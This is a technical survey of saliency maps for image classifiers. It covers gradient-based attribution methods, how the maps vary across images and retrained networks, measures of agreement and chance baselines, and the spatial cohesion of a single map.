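# Measuring the variability of saliency explanations across images and across models

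## Gradient-based saliency maps and the sources of their variation

A saliency map is an array the size of an image that gives each pixel or region a score for its influence on a neural network's output. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the picture, so that a viewer can see which parts counted most towards, say, the label "gazelle". Developers use such maps to debug image classifiers, and scientists use them to look for the visual features that go with a disease. (Vision scientists use the same term for a prediction of where people look first in a scene, which is a different object.)

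The main criticism of these maps in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* is that a reader can reject an explanation that obviously makes no sense but has no ground truth to confirm one that looks right. It is much easier to measure how much the maps change and under what conditions. They change from one image to the next, and also when someone trains the same network architecture a second time.

### What a classifier computes

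A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the brightness in red, green and blue. A photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes this list, $x$, and returns a score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

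The model computes the scores from the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the scores fit a set of labelled images. Below, "network" means one trained model with one set of weights, so two training runs of the same design give two networks.

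Gradient-based methods build the map from derivatives, which measure how fast a class score rises or falls when one pixel, or one value in an internal layer, changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these derivatives in a single backward pass, so the maps take little compute.

### Five methods

The plain input gradient goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a case where the answer is obvious. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would give its importance. A deep network's score is no such sum, but close to any particular image it behaves approximately like one, and the weights in that local approximation are the derivatives:

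$$S_i(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For colour images, they kept the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three channels. They used the class score before the softmax because a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, add that the gradient of the probability approaches zero as the probability nears zero or one, so a very confident network would produce a nearly blank map.

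Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$S_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a purely linear model, this product is exactly the pixel's contribution to the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pixel with value zero always gets zero saliency, so if zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

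Integrated Gradients deals with flat spots. Take the one-input function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is plainly the reason why the output is 1 and not 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the real image, and multiply by the distance each pixel has travelled:

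$$S_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

In the flat-spot example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. The scores of all pixels add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral, and users can check whether the steps were fine enough by seeing how closely the scores add up to this difference.

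SmoothGrad is a wrapper that fits around any of the other methods. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages them:

$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} S(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. They argue that the derivatives of a ReLU network can change sharply between images that people cannot tell apart, so a local average is more informative than the derivative at a single point.

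Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels, usually at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter $k$ yields a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly the filter responds at each place. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted grids:

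$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad S = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k a_k A^k \Big)$$

The final ReLU in Grad-CAM keeps only the regions that raise the class score. For some common designs the map is computed on a grid of only 14 by 14, which software then stretches to the size of the image. Neighbouring pixels therefore get similar scores whatever the network has computed, which is partly why a Grad-CAM map looks smoother than a pixel-level gradient.

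### A two-pixel example

An "image" with two pixels is enough to show how a gradient can jump while the output hardly moves. Let both brightnesses run from 0 to 1, and let the score be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 4\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$

No viewer could see the difference between the images (0.6, 0.499) and (0.6, 0.501), and the score goes from 0.600 to 0.604. Each map below gives the score of the first pixel, then the second.

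| Method | Map at (0.6, 0.499) | Map at (0.6, 0.501) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Gradient times input | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 2.004) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0.004) |
| SmoothGrad on the plain gradient, σ = 0.1, very many copies | (1, 1.98) | (1, 2.02) |

Under the plain gradient, the second pixel goes from irrelevant to four times as important as the first. Integrated Gradients changes by exactly as much as the score, as completeness guarantees. SmoothGrad also hardly changes, but only because the table assumes very many copies. Each copy contributes 0 or 4 with about equal chance, so with 50 copies the average varies by about 0.28 from one run to the next, far more than the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM does not apply because the function has no convolutional layer. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation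 Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows the same effect with a single ReLU whose bias is −10. As the input passes 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10, with −10 assigned to the bias, while the output is still close to zero.

The jumpy map gives the correct local slope, which at (0.6, 0.501) is 4 along the second pixel. Real networks contain many such kinks, and it is hard to tell how much of the speckle in a gradient map comes from them. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the speckle reflects something true about how networks classify or something more superficial. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the matter as uncertain.

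### What can change a map

A saliency map is a function $S(x, w)$ of the image $x$ and the trained weights $w$, where $S$ is the saliency method. Woerl and colleagues use essentially this notation and add that $w$ is determined by the starting weights, the dataset and the random choices made during training. A map can change only if $x$, $w$ or $S$ changes.

Through $x$ comes the image: a different picture, or the same picture altered slightly, as in the two-pixel case.

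A saliency map depends on the class being explained, the method and the method's settings. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" ought to differ from the map for "dog". This complicates comparisons between networks, because many people explain each network's top prediction. If two networks disagree about the label, their maps explain different classes and can be expected to differ. The settings include the baseline for Integrated Gradients, the noise level and number of copies for SmoothGrad, and the layer for Grad-CAM. The treatment of signs also matters. A white ball on a dark background can give positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, so a map of absolute values may look quite different from a map of signed values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method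 is free of assumptions, and they want authors to publish those assumptions along with the heatmap.

The random seed, the training data and the architecture all affect the saliency map through the weights $w$. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, the order of the data and which units dropout switches off. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats it as common knowledge that maps depend on the seed. The training data can differ entirely or by a single example. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) combine the random variation in seed and data into one "random state", from which a training pipeline produces a model. Changing the architecture can also change the number of weights, but the maps can still be compared side by side because they have the size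 of the image.

Why should $w$ matter at all if two networks classify equally well? Part of the answer is a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, and two networks with different weights but identical scores on every possible input get identical maps. So when such maps differ, with the class and settings held fixed, the networks really do compute different functions. (Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, because it reads an internal layer.)

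Identical labels are a much weaker condition than identical scores. Black and colleagues prove that for any two-class classifier and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function $g$, even one unrelated to the classifier, another classifier exists that assigns the same label to every input and has the gradients of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. They construct it by shifting $g$ up by a constant until it is positive wherever the original classifier assigns the positive label, and down until it is negative wherever the original assigns the negative label. Adding a constant does not change the gradient. Accuracy on a test set therefore puts almost no limit on the gradients. The theorem shows only that such classifiers can exist, so how much gradients differ between ordinary training runs has to be measured.

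### Images as rows, networks as columns

The data in a study of this variation form a table with one row per image and one column per network. Each cell holds the saliency map for that image and network, with the class, method and settings held fixed across the table.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | $S(x_1, w_1)$ | $S(x_1, w_2)$ | $S(x_1, w_3)$ |
| Image 2 | $S(x_2, w_1)$ | $S(x_2, w_2)$ | $S(x_2, w_3)$ |
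| Image 3 | $S(x_3, w_1)$ | $S(x_3, w_2)$ | $S(x_3, w_3)$ |

In a table of saliency maps with one row per image and one column per network, the variation down a column is the spread over images, and the variation along a row is the spread over networks. Some variation may come from a particular pairing of image and network, as when Network 2 gives an unusual map for Image 3 and for no other image. Statisticians call this an interaction, and detecting it requires a table with several rows and several columns.

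The maps in a row all cover the same pixels, so it makes sense to average them or compare them pixel by pixel with a similarity measure. Comparing the maps in a column this way would mostly pick up differences between the pictures, since the top left corner may be sky in one and a dog's ear in the next. The usual solution is to reduce each map to a single number, such as the compactness of its bright region, and study how that number varies. The term "cohesion" has no settled definition and can refer to either the agreement within a set of maps or the compactness of one map, so a cohesion score means little unless its author specifies which it measures.

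Most people who make saliency maps have only one network, so they can't measure how the maps vary across networks, however many images they add. A study that uses several networks also needs to state how they differ, because variation across networks that differ only in their seed is a different quantity from variation across networks that differ in training data or architecture.

### Explaining the network or explaining the data

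Whether the spread along a row is a problem depends on what the map is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two purposes. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, the applicant wants to know why and what to change. The explanation has to be "true to the model", because that model made the decision. In the second example, a cancer biologist fits a model to gene expression in leukaemia patients to find the genes that determine the response to a drug. She isn't interested in that particular model, since many others might fit equally well, and wants an explanation that is "true to the data".

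Chen and colleagues were writing about Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features by averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added. Users who want to explain the model can choose a formula that gives no credit to features the model ignores, while those who want to explain the data can choose one that shares credit among correlated features. The gradient methods above don't offer this choice. A derivative always describes the network it was computed from, so any claim about the data has to be inferred through that network.

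Woerl and colleagues share the biologist's purpose. They call an influence on the map "extrinsic" if it has nothing to do with the phenomenon under study, which makes both the starting weights and the architecture nuisances. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) likewise treats contradictory explanations as a problem for people who want to learn about the mechanism behind the data, beyond any single model. In the table, the biologist's columns are repeated measurements of one thing, so disagreement along a row is measurement error. For the loan applicant, there is only one column. A retrained network is a different network, so its map casts no doubt on the first network's map. That may change if the bank replaces the old model and the same applicant gets a different reason for the same refusal.

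Adding more networks to the comparison corrects only for errors that differ between networks. If every network was trained on the same skewed dataset, they all share that skew, and their saliency maps may consistently reflect it.

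## Measuring agreement between saliency maps

Each row of the image-by-network table holds several maps of the same picture. To quantify how similar they are, a researcher needs a measure that turns two maps into one number and a rule for combining the numbers from all the pairs. Authors usually call the result "consistency". This kind of cohesion is agreement between maps, and it does not depend on whether the bright region within one map is compact.

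Different measures can give very different values for the same pairs of maps. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares a trained network's maps with the same network's maps after its weights were replaced with random numbers. Over 100 photographs, the average Pearson correlation was 0.278, the average cosine similarity 0.357 and the average overlap of the selected regions 0.042.

### Six measures for two maps

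Write the two maps as lists $a$ and $b$ of $n$ scores, one per pixel. Pearson correlation subtracts each map's average and then compares the deviations:

$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between two saliency maps ranges from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to either map, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the correlation. A few very bright pixels can determine most of its value.

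Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order of the scores counts. Bright pixels no longer dominate the result, but the many background pixels with scores near zero are spread over most of the ranks, so their noise counts as much as the peaks. The two correlations can differ on the same pair of maps. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomising a network's final classification layer lowered the Spearman correlation with the original maps more than the Pearson correlation.

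Cosine similarity is the Pearson formula without the subtraction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If two saliency maps have no negative scores, their cosine similarity cannot be negative. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from the study of image quality. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, give it as

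$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software usually evaluates this formula in a small sliding window and averages the results, so an empty corner counts as much as the object in the middle. Scale matters too. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are negligible, a map and a copy of it with every score doubled have an SSIM of 0.64, although their Pearson correlation is 1.

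Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of each map. Some authors report the share of these $k$ pixels that the two maps have in common. Others report intersection over union (IoU), the number of shared pixels divided by the number selected in either map. When half the selected pixels match, the share is 0.5 and the IoU is 0.33.

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between probability distributions, so 0 means identical. Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Black Box*, scale every score to lie between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability that the pixel is important. With $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the uncertainty of such a probability, their measure amounts to

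$$\text{JSD}(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[ H\!\left(\frac{a_i+b_i}{2}\right) - \frac{H(a_i)+H(b_i)}{2} \right]$$

The divergence is an average over pixels, so two maps that are dark almost everywhere have a low divergence even when their bright spots are in different places.

| Measure | What makes no difference to it | What two unrelated maps score |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Brightness and contrast of a map | 0 on average |
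| Spearman | Any change that keeps the order of the scores | 0 on average |
| Cosine | Overall scale | 0 if scores average zero, 0.75 if they spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| SSIM | Whether a window holds anything important | Near 0 where both maps vary, near 1 where both are flat and equal |
| Top-$k$ overlap (IoU) | Order within the top $k$, and everything below it | 0.03 for the top 5%, 0.14 for the top 25% |
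| Jensen-Shannon, per pixel | Whether agreement lies in bright or dark pixels | 0.15 if scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, less if most are near 0 |

Apart from SSIM, which compares windows, these measures compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other map. Two maps that each mark a single, different pixel get the same score whether those pixels are neighbours or lie in opposite corners. Earth mover's distance takes the distance between pixels into account. It measures the least effort needed to shift the brightness of one map until it matches the other, but it is slow to compute.

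### Choosing a chance level

The values in the table's last column assume that the scores are pure noise, which is a very easy baseline to beat. Real maps share features that don't depend on the picture, such as a tendency towards the centre or a certain blur. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) measured this effect on maps of where people look by comparing the true map of each of 300 photographs with a uniform map and with the map of a different photograph. The average Pearson correlation was 0.00 with the uniform map and 0.20 with the map of the different photograph. Histogram intersection scales each map to sum to one, then adds up the smaller of the two scores at every pixel. Even the uniform map scored 0.33 on this measure.

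*AtomEx* (2026) applies the same idea to networks trained with three different random seeds. The study compares the regions that count in favour of "beagle" or "school bus" in 120 images, and its chance level comes from taking the second network's map on another image of the same class. The IoU between seeds was 0.55 for beagles and 0.75 for school buses, against chance levels of 0.16 and 0.17. A simple correction puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

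$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\text{chance}}}{1 - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

The corrected scores are 0.46 and 0.70. *AtomEx* also reports how well the seeds agree on dividing the region into parts, but only for pixels that both networks count as positive. This leaves out the pixels where the seeds disagree most, as the study notes.

A third possible baseline keeps the same image and randomises the network, as in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. It measures how much of the agreement comes from the image and the saliency method alone, which for some methods is nearly all of the agreement.

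Even when scores are compared with a chance level, the same damage to a map affects some measures more than others. Bylinskii and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the above-average pixels from each map and compared the result with the original. Pearson correlation fell from 1 to 0.85, which is 15 percent of the distance to chance, and histogram intersection fell from 1 to 0.78, which is 33 percent. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to Jensen-Shannon divergence but has no upper limit, ended up worse than chance because it heavily penalises a zero where the other map has a positive score.

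### Signs and scaling

The four-pixel maps $a = (4, 3, 2, 1)$ and $c = (-4, 3, 2, 1)$ differ only in the sign of the first pixel. Before comparing maps, some authors keep the signs, some take absolute values, and some set negative scores to zero, as the final ReLU in Grad-CAM does.

| Measure | Signed scores | Absolute values | Negative scores set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
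| Pearson | −0.58 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Cosine | −0.07 | 1 | 0.68 |
| SSIM (one window, $c_1 = c_2 = 0$) | −0.16 | 1 | −0.18 |
| Top two pixels in common | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The ranks of $a$ are 4, 3, 2, 1 and those of $c$ are 1, 4, 3, 2, so the squared differences add up to 12 and the Spearman correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 12 / (4 \cdot 15) = -0.2$. The two maps agree perfectly or slightly disagree depending on how negative scores are handled, a step that methods sections often describe only briefly. Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot take negative scores, so its users have to decide how to handle them before computing it.

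The same thing happens with real networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the Spearman correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and so did SSIM. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same early drop in Spearman correlation for Integrated Gradients.

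Both results are correct. With a black baseline, these two methods scale each pixel's derivatives by its brightness. Dark pixels get small scores and bright pixels can get large ones whatever the derivatives are, so the outline of a bird remains visible in the map even when the network can no longer recognize birds. A study that compares absolute values of such maps across networks will find substantial agreement even if the networks have nothing in common. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, is a more extreme case. Its maps did not change at all when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights.

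The sign of a plain gradient can flip with an object's brightness even though the network relies on the object either way, so authors should not always keep the signs when comparing maps. A sign flip is a real disagreement only if the user wants to know which way the evidence points, rather than just where it is.

Dividing each map by its largest score leaves both correlations unchanged but changes SSIM, per-pixel divergence and any overlap computed with a fixed cut-off, such as the 0.5 in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. One extreme pixel can push all the others below 0.5. A cut-off at the top 5 percent avoids this problem because it always selects the same number of pixels.

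### Blur and resolution

Blurred maps tend to agree more, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that each network's map is a shared pattern with variance 1 plus noise of its own with variance $v$. The Pearson correlation between two such maps is $1/(1+v)$. Replacing each pixel by the average of the $m$ pixels around it divides the noise variance by $m$, and if the shared pattern is smooth at that scale it hardly changes. The correlation rises to

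$$r = \frac{1}{1 + v/m}$$

With $v = 9$, the original maps from the two networks correlate at 0.1. Averaging the same maps over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels raises the correlation to 0.5, and blocks of 9 by 9 raise it to 0.9. The correlation of 0.9 shows that the maps agree on the coarse pattern, but it isn't evidence for any detail smaller than a block.

Low resolution also makes the correlations that arise by chance between unrelated maps larger. For $n$ independent pixels, the Pearson correlation of unrelated maps varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.004 for a map of 224 by 224 pixels and 0.07 for a Grad-CAM grid of 14 by 14. Stretching the grid to the size of the photograph adds no independent pixels, so a statistical test that treats all 50,176 pixels as independent will find nearly every correlation significant.

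In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained each of six architectures ten times to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, then compared the ten maps each architecture produced for each test image. With Grad-CAM, the maps from VGG16 had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.99 and an IoU of 0.81 for the top 5 percent of pixels. With LIME, which switches patches of the image on and off and fits a linear model to the effect, the values for the same networks were 0.85 and 0.43. They suggest that the smoothness of Grad-CAM maps or the extra noise LIME introduces may explain the difference.

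In his master's thesis, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) studied RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image many times and records how the class score responds, and a variant of his own. Blurring the covering masks more strongly made maps from repeated runs more alike on average. But the maps that became more consistent usually did not improve much on a test of how quickly the class score changes when the highest-scoring pixels are added or removed. He also describes the limiting case in which the masks cover nothing, so every run immediately gives the same map, but that map contains no information about the image.

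Noise, by contrast, lowers SSIM. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the expected magnitude of SSIM is smallest when one map has zero covariance with the other, as random noise does, even after normalisation. A noisy saliency method will therefore produce maps with low SSIM even for nearly identical networks. If the method has a random component, researchers can check for this by running it twice on the same network. The plain gradient has no random component, so repeated runs give identical maps and its noise has to be judged in some other way.

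### From pairs to a set of maps

With $M$ maps of one image there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, and the usual score for the whole set is the mean similarity $s$ over all of them:

$$A = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(S_i, S_j)$$

Nieradzik and colleagues, Sakowicz, and Re Depaolini and Hasson all use this formula, with different choices of $s$. Ten maps give 45 pairs.

Very different patterns of agreement can produce the same mean score. If nine of ten networks produce identical maps and the tenth produces an unrelated one, 36 pairs score 1, nine pairs score 0, and the mean is 0.8. The mean is also 0.8 if all ten networks differ mildly from one another and every pair scores 0.8. If four networks split into two groups of two, with perfect agreement within each group and none between them, the mean is 0.33, which doesn't show that there are two distinct explanations. Printing the full matrix of pairwise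 scores solves this problem with little effort.

For Pearson correlation it is possible to say exactly what the mean keeps. Shift and scale each map so that its scores average zero and their squares sum to one. If $\bar r$ is the mean correlation over pairs, the squared length of the average map is

$$\lVert \bar z \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + (M-1)\,\bar r}{M}$$

$\bar r$ measures how much of the maps remains after averaging, but not how the rest is arranged. The squared length of the averaged map cannot be negative, so $\bar r$ cannot fall below $-1/(M-1)$. This minimum is −1 for two maps, which can be exact opposites, but about −0.11 for ten.

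The pairs are also not independent. Each of the ten maps appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so one odd network lowers nine scores. An error bar computed as if the 45 scores were independent will generally be too narrow. A better method is to leave out one network at a time and recompute the mean. In the example with one odd network, leaving out that network raises the mean from 0.8 to 1, while leaving out any other lowers it to 0.78, so the recomputed means also show which network is odd.

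### Telling networks apart by their maps

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) considered cosine similarity and root mean square error too insensitive to the small changes that interested them. They instead asked whether a simple classifier could identify which of two networks a saliency map came from.

Their general definition starts from the separability of two training variants, $a$ and $b$, of the same design:

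$$S_{(a,b)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(m_{a,i},\, m_{b,i}\big), \qquad C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} S_{(a,b)}$$

Here $m_{a,i}$ and $m_{b,i}$ are the two networks' saliency maps for image $i$, $D$ measures the difference between two maps on a scale from 0 to 1, $N$ is the number of images, and $\alpha$ is the number of comparisons. The consistency $C$ is one minus the mean separability.

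In the experiments, a logistic regression takes the place of $D$. Watson and colleagues computed maps from both networks for the test images, labelled each map with its network, and trained the regression to predict the label. If $M_{(a,b)}$ is its accuracy, averaged over ten-fold cross-validation, then

$$S_{(a,b)} = 2\,\lvert M_{(a,b)} - 0.5 \rvert$$

Separability is 1 when the accuracy is 1, and 0 when the accuracy is 0.5, which is chance level. For four convolutional networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits and differing only in their seed, the six accuracies ranged from 0.973 to 0.979. The mean separability is therefore about 0.95 and the consistency about 0.05.

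The experiments varied the random seed, the order of the training data and the dropout rate, but kept the same split between training and test images. They used MNIST and 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (fluid in the lungs). The saliency methods were Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

| Design | Data | Saliency method | Consistency $C$ | Accuracy on the task |
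|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | SHAP | 0.94 | 94.1% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | SHAP | 0.22 | 99.1% |
| Fully connected network | MNIST | SHAP | 0.07 | 98.1% |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | SHAP | 0.07 | 99.0% |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | SHAP | 0 | 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0 | 99.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 75.7% |
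| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 75.7% |

Consistency was similar whichever condition changed. For the fully connected network, it was 0.062 when only the data order changed, 0.066 when only the seed changed, and 0.069 when only dropout changed. The paper's abstract gives an average of about 33 percent for neural networks, but that figure matches only the X-ray networks with SHAP. Every neural network on MNIST scored lower. By contrast, the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, should score near 1, because its training problem has a single best solution that should not depend on the seed or the data order.

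Consistency can be 0 even when two networks produce nearly identical maps, because the classifier needs only one reliable difference to tell them apart. Suppose the maps are identical except that one background pixel always scores 0 in the first network and 0.01 in the second. A logistic regression that is free to use large weights can separate the maps perfectly, so $C = 0$, while the Pearson correlation for every image is close to 1. Consistency can also be 1 when the networks disagree about every image. Suppose the second network gives each image the map that the first network gives to some other image. The two sets of maps are identical as collections, so the classifier can do no better than chance and $C = 1$. This happens because the logistic regression pools all images, whereas the general definition compares maps of the same image.

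The zeros for ResNet18 therefore show that each trained network's maps can be recognised as its own, but not how large the differences between networks are. Some of these differences are probably substantial. Watson and colleagues overlaid the difference between two networks' SHAP maps on three X-rays, and it covered the lungs and heart as well as the background. The score also has little room to vary near its ceiling. On the four MNIST networks, the regression's accuracies differed by at most 0.006, while a Jensen-Shannon divergence for the same pairs ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

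Watson and colleagues also tried to determine whether the inconsistency came from the networks or the saliency methods. They computed two standard quality scores for the maps: infidelity, the error when a map is used to predict how the output changes with the input, and sensitivity, how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. Across the designs, these correlated only weakly with consistency, at 0.4 and −0.3. They concluded that the maps were faithful and the inconsistency came from training. But a weak correlation across about a dozen designs doesn't rule out that the saliency method contributed, particularly for SHAP, which relies on random sampling.

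They also use the internal layers to explain why the maps differ while the predictions agree. Networks with different seeds had similar final layers but very different middle ones. This cannot be the whole explanation for Integrated Gradients, because its maps depend only on the function a network computes. Different middle layers affect these maps only if they make the outputs differ on some inputs, including the darkened versions of the image between the baseline and the original.

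### Comparing agreement scores

The scores in this section cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and most of the differences between them are unrelated to the networks.

| Source | What differed between the maps | Measure | Score | Unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Seed, data order or dropout | $C$ from a classifier | 0 to 0.34 for neural networks | No fixed value |
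| Re Depaolini and Hasson | Seed and training split, with most layers fixed | Pearson, Grad-CAM | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0 for noise |
| *AtomEx* | Seed | IoU | 0.55 and 0.75 | 0.16 and 0.17 |
| Nieradzik and colleagues | Saliency method, same network | Pearson | 0.17 and 0.10 | 0 for noise |
| Nieradzik and colleagues | Saliency method, same network | Jensen-Shannon | 0.05 and 0.06 | 0.15 for evenly spread noise |
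| Sakowicz | Random masks, same network | SSIM | 0.9996 for ResNet50 | Depends on blur and flat areas |

Two agreement scores are comparable only if they use the same measure, and different measures can share a name. Nieradzik and colleagues found Jensen-Shannon divergences of about 0.05 between saliency methods, and Watson and colleagues found about 0.8 between seeds. The first figure is an average over pixels, while the second compares the overall distribution of scores in two collections of maps, so the figures don't show that seeds matter sixteen times as much as methods. A divergence of 0.05 also doesn't indicate close agreement, as the low correlations for the same maps confirm. If 2 percent of the pixels in each map score 1 and the rest score 0, two unrelated maps have a divergence of only 0.04.

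The preprocessing also has to match, including how the maps' signs are treated, how the maps are scaled and where they are cut off. For DenseNet161, Re Depaolini and Hasson report a Pearson correlation of 0.78 between Grad-CAM maps, and an IoU of 0.41, 0.52 or 0.58 when they kept the top 5, 15 or 25 percent of pixels, respectively. Fixed similarity thresholds have the same problem. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts two maps as similar only if their SSIM is at least 0.99, a value taken from research on human image perception. Sakowicz's heavily averaged maps pass easily, but a noisy gradient map could fail because of noise alone.

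Because of the averaging effect, the maps being compared must have the same resolution and blur, and they must come from the same saliency method. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, EfficientNetB3's maps agreed more than DenseNet161's with Grad-CAM (0.85 against 0.78) but less with LIME (0.76 against 0.85). A ranking of architectures by consistency may therefore hold for only one saliency method.

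Agreement scores for two classes can be compared if they use the same measure, preprocessing and resolution, and if their chance levels are the same or the scores are corrected for chance. In *AtomEx*, the measure, preprocessing and resolution are identical for school buses and beagles, and the chance levels differ by 0.01, so the networks' saliency maps do agree more for school buses than for beagles.

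## Measuring the spatial cohesion of a single map

Cohesion can also mean spatial cohesion, the extent to which a map's high scores form a compact, connected region. It can be measured on a single map, whereas agreement scores need at least two.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of methods for the evaluation of explainable AI (VXAI), uses "cohesion" in this sense. It collected 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups. On the accompanying website of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), cohesion means that the relevant information lies in a smooth and coherent region of the input. The definition covers images and time series, where inputs have neighbours, but not tables, where the order of the columns is arbitrary.

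DFKI describes two ways to measure a map's spatial cohesion. The first, credited to Fong and Vedaldi (2017), is the area of the smallest box that encloses the map's high scores. The second, credited to Saifullah and colleagues (2024), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a higher total means a more fragmented map. Both are used because people find condensed, continuous maps easier to read, though such maps may not be faithful.

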